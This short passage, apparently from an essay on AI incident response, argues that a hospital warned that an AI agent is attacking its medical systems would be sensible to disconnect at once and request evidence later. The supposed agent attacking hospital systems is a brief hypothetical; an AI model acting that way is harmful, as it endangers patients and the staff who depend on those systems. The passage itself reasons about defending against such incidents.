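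Some decisions can't wait for a joint assessment. If OpenAI warned a hospital that one of its agents was attacking medical systems, the hospital would be sensible to disconnect what it safely could before asking for proof. Disconnecting for an hour would do little damage compared with the harm an attack could cause, so even an uncertain warning could justify it. Staying disconnected for a month would need better evidence, which the hospital would have time to request.
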